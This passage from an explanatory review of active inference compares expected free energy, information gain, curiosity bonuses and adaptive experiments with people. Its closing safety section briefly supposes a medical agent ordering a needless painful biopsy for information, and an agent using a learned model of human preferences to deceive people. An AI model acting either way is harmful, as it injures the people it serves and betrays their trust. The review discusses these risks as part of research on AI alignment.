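Conditional planning makes far more difference in this maze than the information term, which changes almost nothing once the agent plans conditionally.

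Da Costa and colleagues' theorems support the same conclusion. They concern when active inference is Bellman optimal, meaning that it earns the highest possible expected reward from every situation it might reach. Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, quote Richard Bellman's principle that, whatever the first decision, the remaining ones must be optimal for the state it leads to. When an agent can't observe the state directly, its belief takes the place of the state. Judging a first move therefore requires considering the best response to each belief the agent might form.

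Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme is Bellman optimal when planning one step ahead, but this guarantee does not extend to longer plans. The standard scheme averages over all the ways a plan could continue, including ones the agent would reject once it had seen more. The recursive scheme is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world, that its inferences are exact, and that its preferences are concentrated on the most rewarding states. Under these conditions the recursive scheme is the same as backward induction, a standard method that works back from the last decision to the first, and information gain matters only for breaking ties. Da Costa and colleagues caution that the published version of sophisticated inference generally makes approximate inferences, so it may earn less than the optimal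 reward.

Nuijten and de Vries argue that an agent needs both conditional planning and an information term. They designed a maze in which the cue reveals the goal's location but leaves the agent at a random location, so its next move must depend on where it lands. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a safe alternative earns 0.33. Sophisticated inference solved the maze, but the standard scheme could not solve it reliably. Methods without an information term did not seek out the cue. However, those methods let later moves depend on the goal's location even if the agent had not visited the cue, so they planned as if the agent would know the location anyway. The comparison did not include an agent that maximized reward over conditional plans and knew only what it had observed. That agent would have a reason to visit the cue, since acting on it earns 1 point instead of 0.33.

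The information term may be more useful when an agent can't plan far enough ahead to see how an observation will lead to reward. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, study problems in which an agent gives up some reward to make observations and then commits to a final choice. They prove that minimizing the recursive form of expected free energy in these problems is the same as maximizing expected reward plus information gain, with one nat counting as much as one unit of reward. On a grid task, their agent succeeded 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for a planner that looked equally far ahead but maximized only reward. They also varied the weight on information in five environments, and a weight of 1 produced the most reward in two of them and 0.5 in the other three. In one of those three, the penalty for a wrong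 choice was no larger than the reward for a right one, and the agent with a weight of 1 explored too much.

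## Curiosity and goals in artificial agents

How much an active inference agent will give up to learn depends on the strength of its preferences. Wei makes the exchange rate explicit by setting the preferred probability of each outcome in proportion to exp(λR), where R is its reward. After dividing the score by λ, the agent maximizes

expected reward + (1/λ) × information gain.

Suppose an agent can either take a snack or look at a fair coin hidden under a cup. Its log preference for the snack is 0.5 nats higher than for seeing either side of the coin. Looking provides 0.693 nats of information and the snack provides none, so the agent looks. If we double the difference in preference to 1 nat, the agent takes the snack.

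After the first look at the coin, a second gives no new information, so even the agent with the weaker preference chooses the snack. But if someone tosses the coin again after every look, each look gives another 0.693 nats of information, and that agent never eats. Wei warns that information can distract an agent from its task in this way if λ is too low.

In their 2024 paper on agency, Da Costa and colleagues say that active inference "finesses the need for ad-hoc exploration bonuses," which are extra rewards that programmers add to make an agent explore. Their example is a T-maze in which one upper arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. They concede that an agent maximizing only reward would go to the cue first if the programmer charged it a dollar for staying in the middle and counted the loss as $1,001. But they object that nobody can say whether to use 1,001 or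 1,005, and that such choices can change behavior unexpectedly in complex environments. They recommend using the true reward, such as money, and letting the formula produce curiosity and caution.

The programmer still has to choose a rate for converting money into log preferences, which in the example is one nat per dollar. At that rate, learning which arm pays is worth 69 cents. At one nat per thousand dollars, it would be worth $693. Expected free energy doesn't set the rate, so the programmer has to tune the preferences instead of a bonus. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that making preferences more precise shifts the balance toward them, and suggest that an agent might infer such settings itself. The formula does provide a bonus that disappears when there is nothing left to learn.

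### Other kinds of curiosity

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A simple way to make it explore is to have it usually take the action that looks best and occasionally pick one at random. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, point out that random exploration is too slow when there are many possible actions. For example, a program that picks randomly from four moves at each step would make ten correct moves in a row about once in a million attempts.

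A second approach rewards the agent for outcomes it failed to predict. This works as long as its errors come from ignorance, but some outcomes remain unpredictable however much the agent learns. For example, a screen might show one of two pictures at random every second. The best prediction is 50/50, and each new picture still carries a surprise of 0.693 nats, so an agent rewarded for surprise could watch the screen forever.

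Information gain avoids this trap because it can also be written as

information gain = H(predicted outcomes) − average H(outcomes if the state were known).

If the pictures are pure noise, both terms are 0.693 and the gain is zero.

VIME, a reinforcement learning method from 2016, rewards an agent for gaining information about how the world works. Suppose an agent thinks the screen is equally likely to be random or to always show the first picture. Its first look has an expected gain of 0.216 nats. Once the second picture appears, the agent knows that the screen is random, and further looks have no expected gain. Expected free energy can include the same kind of gain, which Sajid and colleagues call novelty, although they leave it out of their maze.

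Whether an active inference agent ignores noise depends on its model. If the programmer treats the current picture as a latent state, the agent learns something new from each picture. Each look then gives the agent 0.693 nats of information, as with the repeatedly tossed coin, so it keeps watching the noise just as an agent that seeks surprise would.

Sajid and colleagues write that, in contrast to active inference, reinforcement learning schemes with added exploration "try to maximize the agent's surprise," meaning its inability to predict the future. This describes prediction-error bonuses fairly, but not the Bayesian methods they go on to list. One of these, Thompson sampling, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. An agent using it would abandon an option known to give a reward half the time for one known to give a reward 90 percent of the time, although the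 first is less predictable. With VIME, another of these methods, the bonus for watching a random screen falls to zero. Sajid and colleagues describe VIME and similar methods as perhaps the closest to active inference, but still object that VIME assumes the agent can observe the state of the world, and so ignores uncertainty about latent states.

### Why add the two terms?

Programmers can justify an exploration bonus by showing that it works. Advocates of active inference make the stronger claim that the information term follows from the free-energy principle. They usually argue that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to keep doing so, and will therefore choose policies that keep its future free energy low.

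In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley reply that this argument requires a definition of future free energy, and that there is more than one. Their version, which penalizes learning, uses the agent's belief after it has seen the outcome:

E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P(o, s)].

Expected free energy uses the agent's earlier belief, Q(s | π), where their version uses Q(s | o, π). This change is equivalent to subtracting the information gain, so they conclude that the information term is present "by construction." Their version also stays at or above the expected surprise, as a natural extension of variational free energy should.

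They suggest a different starting point, in which the agent minimizes the divergence between the future it predicts and the one it wants. Millidge, Seth and Buckley develop this idea for outcomes:

D(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) = −E[ln P(o)] − H(Q(o | π)).

An agent that minimizes the divergence between its predicted and preferred outcomes favors outcomes with high entropy. This entropy equals the information gain plus the ambiguity, so the agent seeks both information and noise. If it has no preference between two pictures, a screen that shows either one with equal probability has a divergence of zero, and a screen that always shows the same one has a divergence of 0.693, although neither screen teaches the agent anything. Expected free energy adds the ambiguity to the divergence, which raises the random screen's score to 0.693, the same as the other screen's.

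Matching a distribution can also reduce reward. Millidge and colleagues describe a choice between an option that wins 90 percent of the time and one that wins 10 percent of the time. People often pick the second option about one time in ten, so they win 82 percent of the time, although always picking the first would win 90 percent. A divergence objective predicts this behavior. They argue that the extra exploration might help in more complex or changing environments, which would be a practical reason for an agent to match distributions.

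Da Costa and colleagues' 2024 derivation starts from physics. They treat the agent and its environment as a single random process and calculate how probable each course of action is. Their main assumption is that the agent is "precise," meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of events in the environment determines everything the agent observes and does. They consider this true of people, who are large enough to obey classical mechanics. Given the agent's history, the negative log probability of a course of action a is

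−ln P(a) = E[ln P(s | a) − ln P(s, o)] + E[ln P(o | s, a) − ln P(a | s, o)].

For a precise agent, the external states s leave no uncertainty about the observations or the actions, so the second average is zero. The first average is the expected free energy, and the agent is more likely to take actions that make it low.

In this derivation, P(s, o) is the probability of what will happen to the agent, averaged over the actions it might take. Da Costa and colleagues interpret this probability as the agent's preferences. Taken literally, this implies that a patient with a chronic illness prefers to be ill. The derivation describes how such an agent behaves, but it doesn't show that the agent is pursuing anything good for itself.

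The precision assumption also removes the ambiguity, so a noisy test satisfies the assumption only if the external states include whatever causes the test's errors. Wei describes the assumption more loosely, as requiring future actions and observations to have matching entropy, and says it remains an open question whether real environments meet this requirement.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, keep variational free energy as the only objective and change the agent's model. They add three "epistemic priors." The first favors plans that keep many future states possible, the second favors states that produce clear observations, and the third favors observations from which the agent can learn about its model. Minimizing variational free energy then means minimizing the average expected free energy plus a penalty for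 changing beliefs. They say they constructed the priors to produce this result. The method lets programmers plan with standard inference tools, but it doesn't explain why an agent should have those priors.

They tested the method in three environments. In a T-maze, the agent with the priors read the cue and found the reward in all 200 runs. Two versions without the priors never read the cue and succeeded about half the time. In the maze where the cue leaves the agent at a random location, the new method succeeded every time, compared with 94 percent for sophisticated inference and 61 percent for the standard scheme. The third task was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nearest squares. The agent succeeded in 89 of 100 runs both with and without the priors, as long as its planner did not treat chance events as something it could control. The agent came across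 the key and door as it moved around, so a separate drive to gather information made no difference.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) compares several methods that treat planning as inference. Each adds different entropy terms to variational free energy, and the full set of terms produces expected free energy. Only the full set performed robustly in all three grid worlds tested, which had different kinds of uncertainty. This is a reason to use expected free energy even if its theoretical origin remains in dispute.

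### Adaptive experiments with people

An experimenter choosing the next question for a participant faces the same trade-off as the simulated mouse. In *Active Inference with People*, Lucas Gautheron, Nori Jacoby and Peter Harrison let a program make that choice during two online trivia experiments with the same 200 participants.

The first experiment measured how much each person knew. The program began without knowing how hard the questions were, and modeled the chance of a correct answer as

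P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

After every answer, the program updated its estimates and chose the question with the highest expected information gain. It stopped when every question's expected gain was below 0.04 nats, which is equivalent to a penalty of 0.04 nats per question. Apart from this penalty, the program had no preferences, so this was Bayesian optimal design.

Participants answered an average of 9.9 questions. To check the method's accuracy, the researchers also simulated it on existing data from people who had answered all 15. The program needed 9.6 questions on average and retained 96 percent of the information about ability (0.76 nats out of 0.79). Its estimates closely matched those from the full data, with an R² of 0.96. Asking the same number of questions at random provided less information. The first participants answered more questions because the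 program was still learning how difficult each one was. The researchers caution that later participants probably get more accurate results, which would be unfair if the test had consequences for the people taking it.

The second experiment was designed to find the questions that best distinguish people with a college education from those without one. Each participant answered five of 15 questions on American history. The program had a log preference of +γ for a correct answer from a college-educated participant or a wrong answer from anyone else, and −γ for the other two combinations, with γ set to 0.1.

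With that setting, information matters most at first. A question the program has never asked offers 0.193 nats of information, while the preference adds at most 0.1, for a question that separates the groups perfectly. As answers accumulate, the information gain shrinks and the preference matters more. The program did try many poor questions early on and concentrated on the good ones later. One of the best asked which president was the first to live in the White House.

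The researchers then compared this method with an even split of the questions, Thompson sampling, and exploration sampling, a variant of Thompson sampling designed for choosing between policies. Using complete answers from another 200 people, they simulated each method 300 times, with pools of 15 and 30 questions, and counted how often it identified the same best question as the full data. Active inference did so up to three times as often as the even split. It was competitive with the two specialized methods and sometimes beat them.

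The comparison is limited because all the simulations drew on one set of answers and neither specialized method was designed for the measure the researchers used. Unlike the other two methods, active inference also took into account that the information from an answer depends on the participant's education. Its results varied with γ, and the researchers warn that a poor choice of γ can undermine data collection. If γ is too high, the program may settle on a bad question before trying the others properly.

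### Explicit goals and safety

Da Costa and colleagues call active inference a recipe for safe decision-making. They argue that a user can write the agent's goals into its model, and that anyone can then explain its behavior as a mixture of exploration and exploitation under that model. If two agents behave differently, their models must differ.

Da Costa and co-authors also say that expected free energy makes agents risk-averse, which they consider crucial for uses such as robot-assisted surgery. In their maze, the active inference agent reads the cue instead of gambling on an upper arm, while an agent that maximizes reward plus information gain is indifferent between the two. But with the preferences they give, both moves have the same expected free energy. The possible gain and loss of $1,000 average out to zero, the same as at the cue. Either move reveals which arm pays, leaves two equally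 likely states and involves no ambiguity. The agent would favor the cue only if the programmer made the loss count for more than the gain, for example by setting it at −1,001, a kind of adjustment they advise against.

A written goal may also leave out something important. Suppose a medical program has a preference for healthy patients but none against causing pain. It may order a painful biopsy because the result is informative, even though the result could not change the treatment. Anyone could explain this decision from the program's model, but the biopsy would still be needless. An agent with a perfectly stated goal may also choose actions that defeat that goal if its model of the world is wrong.

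An agent's behavior is harder to explain when nobody has written down its model. Da Costa and colleagues note that practical systems generally use deep neural networks, and that an agent can learn its preferences as well as its predictions. Its goals may then be no easier to interpret than those of any other neural network. They also say that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model. If so, describing an agent in these terms doesn't by itself make it safer. An agent's behavior also doesn't reveal a unique set of goals. Wei cites a theorem that, for any reward function and any set of choices, some prior beliefs make those choices optimal.

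In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa and other co-authors argue that an aligned agent, one that acts as people want, must learn a good model of human preferences. This could help with goals that nobody can write out in full. If the agent treats those preferences as latent states to infer, it also has a reason to ask people what they want. But its designers must still make it act on the answers for people's benefit, since an agent could also use an accurate model of people's preferences to deceive them.
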